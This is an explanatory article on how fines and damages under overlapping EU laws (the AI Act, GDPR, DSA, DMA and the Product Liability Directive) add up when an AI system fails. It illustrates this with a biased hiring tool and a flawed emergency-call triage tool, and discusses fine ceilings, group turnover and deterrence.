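# How penalties under overlapping EU laws add up for AI failures, and whether they deter too much or too little

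## What does it mean for penalties to stack?

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through several overlapping laws, each with its own penalties. A single failure of an AI system can breach more than one of these laws, so the firm responsible may owe several fines, plus damages to the people it harmed. Penalties stack when these fines and damages add up. This raises a legal question, whether authorities may punish the same failure more than once, and an economic one, whether the total leads firms to take too little care, too much, or about the right amount.

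Suppose a company sells employers recruitment software that reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and shows recruiters the top five. The company trained the software on past hiring decisions, so it marks down women and disabled applicants. To improve the scores, the company also gathers health information from applicants' social media pages without a legal basis.

The company is imaginary, but its CV-ranking tool is an ordinary product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, includes a very similar tool among its examples of high-risk AI and warns that it could exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision.

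### The five laws

Five EU laws matter for AI failures, though they do not all fit this one.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets common rules for the whole EU market to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from the risks of AI. It binds the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Here the software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. Firms can't easily avoid the Act by moving abroad, because the scope clause in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* also covers firms outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it.

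The Act's main duties for recruitment tools do not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The example therefore has to take place after December 2027. Even then, the duties will not cover a tool that was already on the market before they took effect, unless its provider significantly changes the design.

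National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety, enforce much of the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if nothing else is enough. Since the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has taken over two groups of cases. The first covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, such as a large language model) made by the same provider or another company in its group. The second covers AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. So the software company would answer to the AI Office if its own group had built the language model, and to a national authority if it had bought the model from someone else. An employer outside the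 group would answer to a national authority either way.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against misuse of their personal data. It binds organisations that decide why and how to process that data, and those that process it on their behalf. Health data, such as a record of someone's disability, get stricter protection. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and when a case crosses borders, one lead authority normally runs it under the "one-stop-shop" system. *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* (De Gregorio and Demková, 2025) links this arrangement to delays, bottlenecks and forum shopping.

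The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs companies that carry or host other people's content online. Its strictest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines, which must assess the risks their services create, reduce them and undergo audits. The Commission supervises these very large services, and a Digital Services Coordinator in each country supervises smaller ones. The DSA has little relevance to a biased tool that a company sells directly to employers, but it also applies when the same bias is in a system that decides which users of a very large social network see a job advertisement.

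The Digital Markets Act (DMA) tries to keep digital markets open to competitors. It binds only gatekeepers, a few companies whose platforms other businesses can hardly avoid. The Commission designates them and enforces the law. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, judged the DMA's practical reach over AI to be limited because the Commission had not designated AI systems as "core platform services", the category the DMA's duties apply to. A gatekeeper that runs a recruitment service could still breach the DMA by combining personal data across services without consent, which the law requires for certain combinations.

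The Product Liability Directive works differently from the other four. It gives injured people a right to compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without having to prove fault, and national courts apply it when someone sues. The new version covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification*, still find it unclear how far the directive covers AI offered as a service. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software used through the cloud, which removes much of that doubt for a tool like this one.

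Most rejected applicants would still get nothing under the directive. It covers death, personal injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted private data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not trigger liability. An applicant would have to show a covered harm, such as medically recognised damage to psychological health, or sue under another law, such as the GDPR or national anti-discrimination rules.

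So the imaginary company's stack comes mainly from the AI Act and the GDPR. A medical AI system that injured a patient and leaked the patient's records would produce a different stack, with product liability as a large part of it.

### Why one law does not displace another

Under standard legal rules, when two laws conflict, the later one prevails over the earlier, and the more specific over the more general. The AI Act is newer than the GDPR and more specific about AI, so a provider might hope to argue that only the AI Act now applies to its tool.

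EU legislators ensured that compliance with the AI Act is no general defence to a GDPR charge, or vice versa. Wünschelbaum's *Without Prejudice to What?* points to clauses in the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act under which each applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, meaning that it leaves the GDPR in force. The AI Act has similar clauses for the DSA's rules on the liability of online intermediaries and for EU law on consumer protection and product safety. The Product Liability Directive also leaves data protection law and most other claims for damages unaffected.

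One exception is that the AI Act now lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as data on disability, to find and correct bias in their systems. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The software company could rely on this rule to check whether its tool marks down disabled applicants, but not to use health information in the scores. The Commission must also adopt rules by August 2027 that specify where equivalent duties in product safety law replace some AI Act duties, but these rules concern AI in certain regulated products, not CV-ranking software.

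It is less settled how the laws fit together in the remaining cases. Wünschelbaum, who advises Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that the clauses keep the GDPR as the framework while other laws supply content for it. For instance, a cybersecurity duty in another law can provide the legal ground that the GDPR requires for processing data. Braun and colleagues argue that the clauses rarely make clear how two overlapping laws relate, and that firms may wait years for the courts to decide. These positions are compatible, because a firm that follows Wünschelbaum's method for reading the laws together still cannot be certain that an authority or a court will agree.

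The clauses keep both sets of duties in force, so one failure can breach both. Whether two authorities may each impose a fine for it depends on a separate right, *ne bis in idem*, which protects against a second punishment for the same offence.

### Fines, damages and orders

The software company could face three kinds of legal consequence, and only two of them put a sum of money straight onto the stack.

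A fine goes to the state and is meant to punish the firm and deter others. Fines from the AI Office go into the EU's general budget, and rejected applicants receive none of the money. The law caps fines, often based on the firm's worldwide turnover, so the same breach can cost a large company far more than a small one.

Damages compensate victims for harm, so the total depends on what the victims suffered and how many of them sue. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 50,000 people may lead to a large bill or almost none, since many applicants will never learn why they were rejected.

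An authority can order a company to change its conduct, for example by correcting the tool, withdrawing it from sale or recalling it. The order itself involves no payment, but it can hurt more than a fine because a company that must withdraw its only product loses its income. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can back an order with periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until the company obeys. It can also charge the company the full cost of its enforcement work on a breach.

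These penalties are not automatic. The AI Office may fine a firm when it finds a breach, but it doesn't have to. It can also close a case without finding a breach if the firm offers adequate commitments, which then become binding. Listing the penalties a failure could attract is therefore a poor way to predict what the firm will pay.

### Three ways to stack

Penalties can stack when a firm breaches one law in several ways. If the software company used unrepresentative training data, had no proper risk management and kept poor technical records, it committed three breaches of the AI Act. One authority will normally handle all three and can judge them together.

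Penalties can also pile up because several laws apply to the same facts. Braun and colleagues list the overlapping duties, including the AI Act's risk management system and the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, which a firm must carry out before risky data processing. A company that never examined what its tool might do to applicants has probably breached both. Different authorities handle the two cases on different timetables, and neither controls the total penalty. The 2026 amendments address this mainly in their preamble, which calls on authorities enforcing the AI Act and the DSA to take into account earlier final fines for the same conduct.

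Finally, several countries can apply one law to the same firm. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the GDPR coordinates cross-border cases through the one-stop-shop and a European board, while the AI Act spreads oversight among national authorities and the AI Office. If employers in six countries use the tool, up to six market surveillance authorities may look into it. They can propose a joint investigation if a high-risk system presents a serious risk in two or more countries, but they are not required to run one.

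Fines on two independent companies do not stack. If a software company is fined for a badly built tool and an employer is fined for using it carelessly, each pays once for its own breach. Society collects more in total, but each firm's incentive to take care depends on what it expects to pay itself, so a newspaper's total of every fine that followed a scandal doesn't measure that incentive.

### Too much and too little

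Under-deterrence means penalties are so low that firms skip precautions worth more than they cost. Suppose a bias audit would cost the software company €200,000 and spare applicants €1 million of harm. If the company expects to pay only €50,000 in penalties and damages without the audit, and nothing with it, skipping the audit saves the company €150,000.

Over-deterrence means penalties so high that firms give up useful activity or buy precautions worth less than they cost. Fear of a very large total penalty might lead the same company to spend another €2 million on tests that prevent only €100,000 of further harm. The company might also withdraw a tool that, once repaired, would treat applicants more fairly than the human recruiters it replaced. Applicants would be worse off in that case too, although nobody would record this as an AI failure.

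Whether penalties deter too much or too little is a separate question from whether they are legal. Two authorities may each stay within their powers, punish distinct wrongs and respect every procedural right, yet impose a lawful total that is too high because it drives a worthwhile product off the market. Conversely, suppose a data protection authority imposes a small fine, the decision becomes final, and *ne bis in idem* then bars a second authority from punishing the same facts. A second fine would be unlawful even if the company still profited from the breach after paying the first.

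The AI Act requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but this does not quite set a single standard for both concerns. A court reviewing proportionality mainly compares the penalty with the seriousness of the infringement. An economist compares it with the harm done and the chance of the firm being caught. If authorities seldom discover a type of breach, deterring it may require a penalty that looks harsh for the one case they do discover.

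## How large are the fines that one AI failure could bring?

The AI Act, the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA each set ceilings on the fines an authority may impose for particular kinds of breach. Each ceiling is a percentage of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, meaning its sales in all countries over the previous financial year. The AI Act and the GDPR also set a fixed sum, and the higher figure applies, except that the AI Act usually applies the lower one to smaller firms.

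| Law | Kind of breach | AI failure that could trigger it | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited practices | An app makes nude images of real people without their consent | 7% or €35 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | High-risk and transparency duties | A provider trains a CV-ranking tool on unrepresentative data | 3% or €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | A provider gives an authority false test results | 1% or €7.5 million |
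| AI Act, Article 101 | Duties for general-purpose models | A developer releases a very capable model without the required risk evaluation | 3% or €15 million |
| GDPR, Article 83 | Organisational duties | A company screens applicants without an impact assessment | 2% or €10 million |
| GDPR, Article 83 | Basic principles, individual rights, disobeying an order | A company feeds health data into a model without a legal basis | 4% or €20 million |
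| DSA, Articles 52 and 74 | Any duty under the law | A very large platform adds an image generator without assessing its risks | 6% |
| DMA, Article 30 | Gatekeeper duties | A gatekeeper combines personal data across services without consent to train a model | 10%, or 20% for repetition |

The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, except in the AI Act's 1% tier, where the threshold is €750 million.

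### What triggers each fine

The AI Act's highest tier of fines, the 7% tier, applies only to practices that the Act bans. Software that infers employees' emotions from their voices, for example, falls in this tier unless it serves a medical or safety purpose.

The 3% tier covers more ordinary duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and transparency duties such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version of the Act. The hiring-software company would face this tier for its unrepresentative training data. An employer that ignored the instructions for use would face it too, with the percentage applied to its own turnover.

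A few duties are missing from that list, including the duty to support staff's understanding of AI. National authorities can punish breaches of these duties only as far as national law provides. The AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises, because the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lets it fine a firm up to the 3% ceiling for breaching any provision that applies to that firm. It can also fine a firm up to the same ceiling for disobeying an order or breaking a binding commitment, so a firm that ignores the outcome of one case can be fined again.

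Article 101 covers developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a developer that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, such as withdrawing the model. The ceiling for supplying misleading information is 3% under this article, compared with 1% for the provider of an ordinary AI system. A company that builds both a model and the product on top of it can breach both articles.

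The GDPR has two tiers of fines. The lower tier is for breaches of organisational duties such as impact assessments and data security. The upper tier is for breaches of the basic principles (including the need for a legal basis), people's rights over their data, and the stricter rules for sensitive data. It also applies to ignoring an authority's order.

The DSA applies when the AI is part of an online service, such as a recommendation system that steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm. Under Article 74, the Commission can fine very large platforms and search engines up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Under Article 52, each EU country sets the penalties for smaller services, with the same ceiling. Both articles also allow fines of up to 1% for supplying misleading information to regulators.

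A gatekeeper can be fined under the DMA for using AI to break one of the law's duties, for example with a ranking system that favours its products over a rival's, but not merely because an AI system is biased or dangerous. The 20% ceiling applies if the gatekeeper commits the same or a similar breach, on the same platform service, within eight years of an earlier decision against it.

### Penalties that grow by the day

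Three of the four laws also allow periodic penalty payments. The AI Office can now charge a firm up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, and the Commission has similar powers under Article 76 of the DSA and Article 31 of the DMA. For a group with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €2.7 million a day. Thirty days of delay would cost it up to €82 million under one law, and a full year up to €1 billion.

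A firm can stop these payments by complying, so they matter most when compliance is expensive. A company that would lose €5 million a day by switching off its AI product may prefer to pay €2.7 million a day while it argues its case, although the separate fine for disobeying an order makes that riskier.

### How the GDPR limits its own total

Suppose the hiring-software company gathers health data without a legal basis, skips the impact assessment and stores the data insecurely. The ceilings for the three breaches are 4%, 2% and 2% of turnover, or 8% together. But Article 83(3) of the GDPR limits the total fine to the ceiling for the most serious breach when a firm breaches several GDPR provisions through the same or linked processing operations. For a company with €20 billion of turnover, the limit would be €800 million instead of €1.6 billion.

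The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, held in its 2021 decision on WhatsApp that an authority must still consider all the lesser breaches when it sets a fine below the limit. A breach unrelated to the hiring tool, such as a leak of the company's own payroll records, would have its own limit.

Article 83(3) limits GDPR fines only. An AI Act fine for the same hiring tool would not count toward the €800 million limit. The AI Act's penalty articles contain no equivalent limit, although they require authorities to take certain earlier fines into account.

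### Whose turnover counts

A percentage ceiling can be much higher when it is based on the turnover of a whole corporate group rather than that of one company. Under the GDPR, which turnover counts depends on the meaning of "undertaking", a term from competition law. An undertaking is an economic unit that pursues a lasting economic aim, even if it legally consists of several companies.

The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2025), usually known as *ILVA* (case C-383/23). Prosecutors accused ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, of mishandling the stored data of at least 350,000 former customers and asked for a fine of 1.5 million Danish kroner (about €201,000). They based the figure partly on the turnover of ILVA's parent group (about €881 million) as well as ILVA's own (about €241 million). The court in Aarhus fined ILVA only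 100,000 kroner (about €13,400). It found that ILVA had acted negligently rather than deliberately, and that the group's turnover was irrelevant because the prosecutors had charged only ILVA.

On appeal, a higher Danish court asked the Court of Justice which turnover to use. The Court answered that the ceiling depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, as McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* explains. On the figures in the case, 4% of the group's turnover is about €35 million. If only ILVA's turnover counted, 4% would be less than €10 million, so the ceiling would have been the fixed €20 million.

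The Court also distinguished the ceiling from the fine itself. An authority must set the fine according to factors such as the gravity and length of the breach, the number of people affected, and whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently. The group still matters at this stage because a fine can be effective, proportionate and dissuasive only if it reflects the firm's real economic capacity.

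The Danish High Court then imposed the full 1.5 million kroner, according to Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025). That was fifteen times the original fine but only about 0.6% of the ceiling. The case shows that group turnover can raise a fine and that the ceiling is a poor predictor of the fine's actual size.

*ILVA* does not settle which companies belong to an undertaking. McCann FitzGerald consider this the harder question in many cases, because there is no fixed test. They cite LinkedIn, which objected when Ireland's Data Protection Commission used the turnover of its parent, Microsoft, to calculate a fine in 2024, and then appealed. Competition law offers a starting point, since it presumes that a parent controls a subsidiary it owns entirely or almost entirely. Joint ventures and start-ups with a large minority investor are harder to classify.

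The ruling concerns the GDPR, and the wording of the other laws varies. Article 99 of the AI Act also refers to an undertaking, and the 2026 amendments describe separate providers as "forming part of the same undertaking", which suggests the same group-wide meaning. The DMA defines an undertaking to include companies under common control. The DSA and Article 101 of the AI Act instead refer to the provider's turnover, which gives a firm more room to argue that only the turnover of the company running the service, or developing the model, counts.

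### A group with €20 billion of turnover

A technology group with €20 billion of worldwide turnover could be fined up to €1.4 billion under the AI Act, €0.8 billion under the GDPR, €1.2 billion under the DSA and €2 billion under the DMA, assuming that all four laws count the whole group's turnover. These maximum fines add up to €5.4 billion, or 27% of turnover. For a group with a 15% profit margin, that is almost two years' profit.

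One set of facts would rarely expose a company to all four ceilings. Suppose the group runs a very large social network and adds an image generator that undresses people in photos. If the generator lacks adequate safeguards, the group faces the AI Act's top tier of fines. It also faces the GDPR's upper tier if it processes the photos without a legal basis, and the DSA's 6% ceiling if it launched the feature without assessing the risks. These three ceilings add up to €3.4 billion, or 17% of turnover.

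The last €2 billion could be added only if the group were a designated gatekeeper and also breached the DMA, for example by combining users' data from its social network and messaging service without consent to train the generator. Undressing people in photos does not breach the DMA, so this would be a separate act with a different kind of harm, even though it served the same product.

Most AI failures would bring fines under fewer laws and in lower penalty tiers. If the same group sold the biased hiring tool directly to employers, it would face no fines under the DSA or the DMA. Its maximum fines would be 3% of turnover under the AI Act and 4% under the GDPR, or €1.4 billion in total.

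The total could exceed €5.4 billion. If the group also developed the model behind its image generator and broke the rules for general-purpose models, Article 101 of the AI Act could add a fine of up to €600 million. A repeated DMA breach would raise the maximum fine under that law from €2 billion to €4 billion. Together, these would raise the maximum total to €8 billion, or 40% of turnover, before any daily penalties. None of the four laws caps the combined fines, so any cap has to come from the rule against double punishment and the general requirement of proportionality.

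### Smaller firms

The AI Act usually caps a fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) the cap is whichever is lower. SMEs have fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million of turnover or no more than €43 million of assets. A firm with €5 million of turnover that sells a prohibited AI system therefore faces a fine of at most €350,000 (7% of turnover), rather than €35 million.

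The GDPR has no such exception. The same firm's GDPR ceiling remains €20 million, which is four times its annual turnover and 57 times its highest AI Act ceiling. An authority would struggle to defend a fine that large, because the GDPR also requires fines to be proportionate and the Court of Justice ties proportionality to the firm's economic capacity. In practice, proportionality therefore keeps the small firm's GDPR fine well below the ceiling, whereas the AI Act's ceiling may stop an authority from imposing a higher fine that it wants to impose.

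The 2026 amendments created a category of small mid-cap enterprises, which are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The AI Act caps their fines at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover in its 3% and 1% tiers, but not in its 7% tier. The table compares the ceilings for three sizes of firm.

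| Ceiling | Small firm, €5 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | Group, €20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practice | €350,000 | €35 million | €1.4 billion |
| AI Act, high-risk or transparency duty | €150,000 | €3 million | €600 million |
| AI Act, general-purpose model | €15 million | €15 million | €600 million |
| GDPR, upper tier | €20 million | €20 million | €800 million |
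| DSA | €300,000 | €6 million | €1.2 billion |
| DMA | Not a gatekeeper | Not a gatekeeper | €2 billion |

According to the amendments' preamble, the new category should help firms grow without suddenly facing the rules for large companies. But the maximum fine for prohibited practices still jumps when a firm outgrows the SME definition. For a firm with €50 million of turnover, it rises tenfold, from €3.5 million to €35 million.

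Developers of general-purpose models get no relief, because the SME rule covers only fines under Article 99. A start-up with an annual turnover of €5 million that trains and releases such a model could be fined up to €15 million under Article 101, three times its turnover.

A change of ownership can raise a firm's maximum fine even more than growth can. If the €20 billion group bought the €5 million firm outright, the firm would lose its SME status, because the definition counts linked companies. Its maximum fine for a prohibited practice would rise 4,000-fold, from €350,000 to €1.4 billion, even though its product and the risks were the same.

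### What is in force now

The GDPR, the DSA and the DMA already apply in full, but the AI Act applies in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU's legal database lists as in force, changed several of the AI Act's dates.

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. If the hiring tool's bias were discovered today, in December 2026, the company would face no fine for breaching the high-risk duties. It would mainly risk a fine up to the GDPR maximum.

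Other parts of the AI Act already carry fines. The original list of banned practices has applied since February 2025, and the penalties for them since August 2025. Most transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

The ban on "nudification" tools also took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, and both bans fall in the 7% tier.

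A provider can breach these bans without meaning to offer such a tool. The bans also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The developer of an ordinary image generator with weak filters can therefore face the same maximum fine as the maker of a purpose-built "undressing" app, though an authority would probably fine the app's maker more heavily. Someone using a system professionally breaches the bans only by using it in order to make such material.

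The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. But according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, developers still have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It also supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same group, with some exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in products covered by EU product safety laws, AI for critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Recruitment tools are not among the exceptions.

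The AI Office has five years to impose a fine over a system it supervises. If the breach is continuing, the five years start on the day it ends. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

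## How do damages claims add to the fines?

The caps on fines do not limit the damages a firm owes to people its AI harms, so damages can exceed the fine, particularly when the system injures many people.

The AI Act gives victims no right to damages. They can complain to an authority, but to get compensation they have to sue under another law (Picart-Cartron, 2026, *AI and Personal Data Regulation*). The main routes are the Product Liability Directive, for injuries and damaged property, and the GDPR, for misuse of personal data.

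### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers software and AI systems as well as other products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

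A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if another firm built it. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. A patient injured by a faulty medical chatbot may therefore be able to sue both the company that sells the chatbot and the developer of the language model inside it. Each can be liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

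AI systems often change after they go on sale. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after launch, but this defence fails if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within their control. In the directive's preamble, the European Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

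A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Picart-Cartron argues that this defence greatly weakens protection against products that keep evolving. But that time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that can still update its AI system cannot rely only on what experts knew at launch.

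Compensation covers all financial losses that result from a covered harm, such as medical costs and lost income, and also pain and suffering if national law allows it. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the country's states, notes that the reform abolishes the deductible for property damage and the cap on liability for personal injury.

### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

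Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless they are substantially modified. According to the new directive's preamble, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification. An AI system launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if its learning changed it substantially.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

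If a country misses the deadline, people injured there cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, because a directive binds only the state until it becomes national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant may still have a weaker case than in Germany.

The rules will also vary between countries that have acted. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to prove their case.

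### From an AI Act breach to a damages award

Suppose a company with 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover launches software in 2028 that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which the AI Act classes as a high-risk use. The company trained the software mostly on calls about men's heart attacks, so it often ranks women's calls too low. The company also left out the automatic logging that the Act requires. A woman waits an hour for an ambulance and suffers permanent heart damage.

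The national market surveillance authority finds that the training data and the missing logs breach the Act. It fines the company €3 million, well below the €15 million ceiling. The woman then sues for damages.

She has to prove that she suffered an injury, that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The company holds most of the evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as how accurately the software ranked women's calls in tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.

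She can also use the AI Act breach to establish the defect. Courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The preamble mentions products that lack a legally required logging function. A purely administrative breach, such as failing to register the system in an EU database, would probably not help her, because registration is not meant to prevent heart damage. Courts have not yet decided which AI Act duties count as safety requirements under this rule.

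The authority's decision is useful evidence, but the directive does not require the court to follow it. A recall of the software would not by itself create a presumption that it was defective. But the claimant doesn't need to wait for a fine, because she can prove the breach herself.

If the claimant has established the defect, and defects of that kind typically cause injuries like hers, the court presumes that the defect caused her injury. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI works.

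The company can rebut these presumptions, for example by showing that she would have waited an hour anyway because no ambulance was free. But it cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming a dispatcher who failed to correct the ranking, or by citing a contract that excludes liability.

Businesses worry about how courts will use these presumptions. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. Participants at a Brussels roundtable in March 2026 warned that inconsistent national laws could lead to more litigation.

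Suppose the court awards the woman €300,000. If 30 patients win similar awards, the company owes €9 million in damages, three times the fine. The total of €12 million is 6% of its turnover. The company may also have to pay damages years later. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's launch, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

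### Compensation for misuse of personal data

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for harm from a breach of the regulation, including non-material harm such as distress. If the hiring-software company gathers applicants' health data without a legal basis, the applicants can claim under this article.

The GDPR has applied since 2018, but Kohajda and Otta note that the Court of Justice gave its first judgment on compensation only in May 2023. The case concerned the Austrian postal company, Österreichische Post, which had collected information on people's political preferences. According to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules infringement of GDPR does not, by itself, confer right*, the Court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that even harm that is not serious can qualify.

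In a later case, *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*, the Court held that Article 82 serves to compensate people, not to punish or deter, according to Houthoff's *Article 82 GDPR* (2024). An organisation is liable only if it was at fault, but courts presume fault unless the organisation proves otherwise. The degree of fault does not affect the award for non-material harm. According to the law firm CMS, the Court confirmed in June 2024 that even a deliberate breach does not raise the award, and that a small sum is enough if it fully compensates for minor harm.

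Intent can therefore raise a GDPR fine but not the damages. Suppose the hiring-software company's misuse of health data causes €100 of distress to each of 50,000 applicants, or €5 million in total. If only 1,000 sue, the company pays €100,000. A court cannot increase those awards to make up for the 49,000 who did not sue.

### Claims against platforms and collective claims

Under Article 54 of the DSA, only users of an online service ("recipients of the service") can seek compensation for losses caused by the provider's breach of that law. Suppose a stranger uploads a woman's photo to a platform's image generator to make a fake nude of her. If she doesn't use the platform, she may have no claim under Article 54, although she could still have one under the GDPR.

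Few people will go to court over €100, but the EU's Representative Actions Directive, adopted in 2020, allows approved organisations such as consumer associations to sue on behalf of many consumers at once. It covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act. The directive creates no new right to damages, so consumers harmed by a breach of the AI Act still need another law that entitles them to compensation. If an authority has made a final decision that the company broke the law, the organisation can use that decision as evidence.

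The size of a collective claim depends partly on whether people have to sign up or are included unless they opt out. The directive largely leaves this choice to each country. Job applicants may not count as consumers. If they don't, a claim over the hiring tool would have to rely on the GDPR's own rules on representation or on national law.

Collective claims have so far added little to the cost of GDPR breaches in France. Picart-Cartron identifies two French actions, one against Facebook and one against Google, both launched in 2019 with no public news of their progress since.

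### Why a fine does not block damages

The rule against double punishment, *ne bis in idem*, can apply to regulatory fines because courts may treat them as criminal. It does not cover ordinary damages, which only compensate for a loss, so the company in the emergency-call example cannot use a fine it has already paid as a defence against its victims' claims.

The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a Hungarian case (C-132/21), that under the GDPR people can complain to a data protection authority and bring a civil claim at the same time, independently of each other. Picart-Cartron argues that the same reasoning applies to the AI Act. This is plausible because the AI Act's complaints procedure also leaves other remedies unaffected.

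The answer would be less clear if a court awarded punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss to punish the defendant. The Court has ruled these out under Article 82, and the preamble to the Representative Actions Directive advises against them. Picart-Cartron notes that French collective actions do not allow them either.

When authorities set fines under the AI Act and the GDPR, they must consider what the firm did to mitigate the harm. A firm that compensates victims early may therefore receive a lower fine, but damages do not reduce a fine automatically.

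### Can firms insure against the bill?

Firms can generally insure against damages, although policies usually exclude harm the firm caused deliberately. Whether they can insure against fines depends on national law, and many legal systems do not allow it because insurance would let the firm escape its punishment.

Insurance can therefore change whether the fine or the damages cost a firm more. If the emergency-call company's policy covers all damages above the first €500,000, the company pays that amount plus the €3 million fine, for a total of €3.5 million instead of €12 million. Its premiums may rise afterwards.

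Existing insurance policies may not fully cover the new liability. Reed Smith advises firms to check whether theirs cover software defects, lost data and psychological injury. A German trade notice, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), also warns of gaps in business insurance. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

### Which harms are left out

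The table shows how the available routes depend on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Product Liability Directive | Other possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| A triage tool's error injures a patient | Yes | National negligence law |
| An AI assistant deletes someone's family photos | Yes | Contract law |
| A chatbot leaks someone's health records | No | GDPR |
| A hiring tool rejects an applicant because of a disability | Only for a covered harm, such as medically recognised psychological injury | National anti-discrimination law, usually against the employer |
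| An AI agent loses a customer's savings | No | Contract law or national negligence law |

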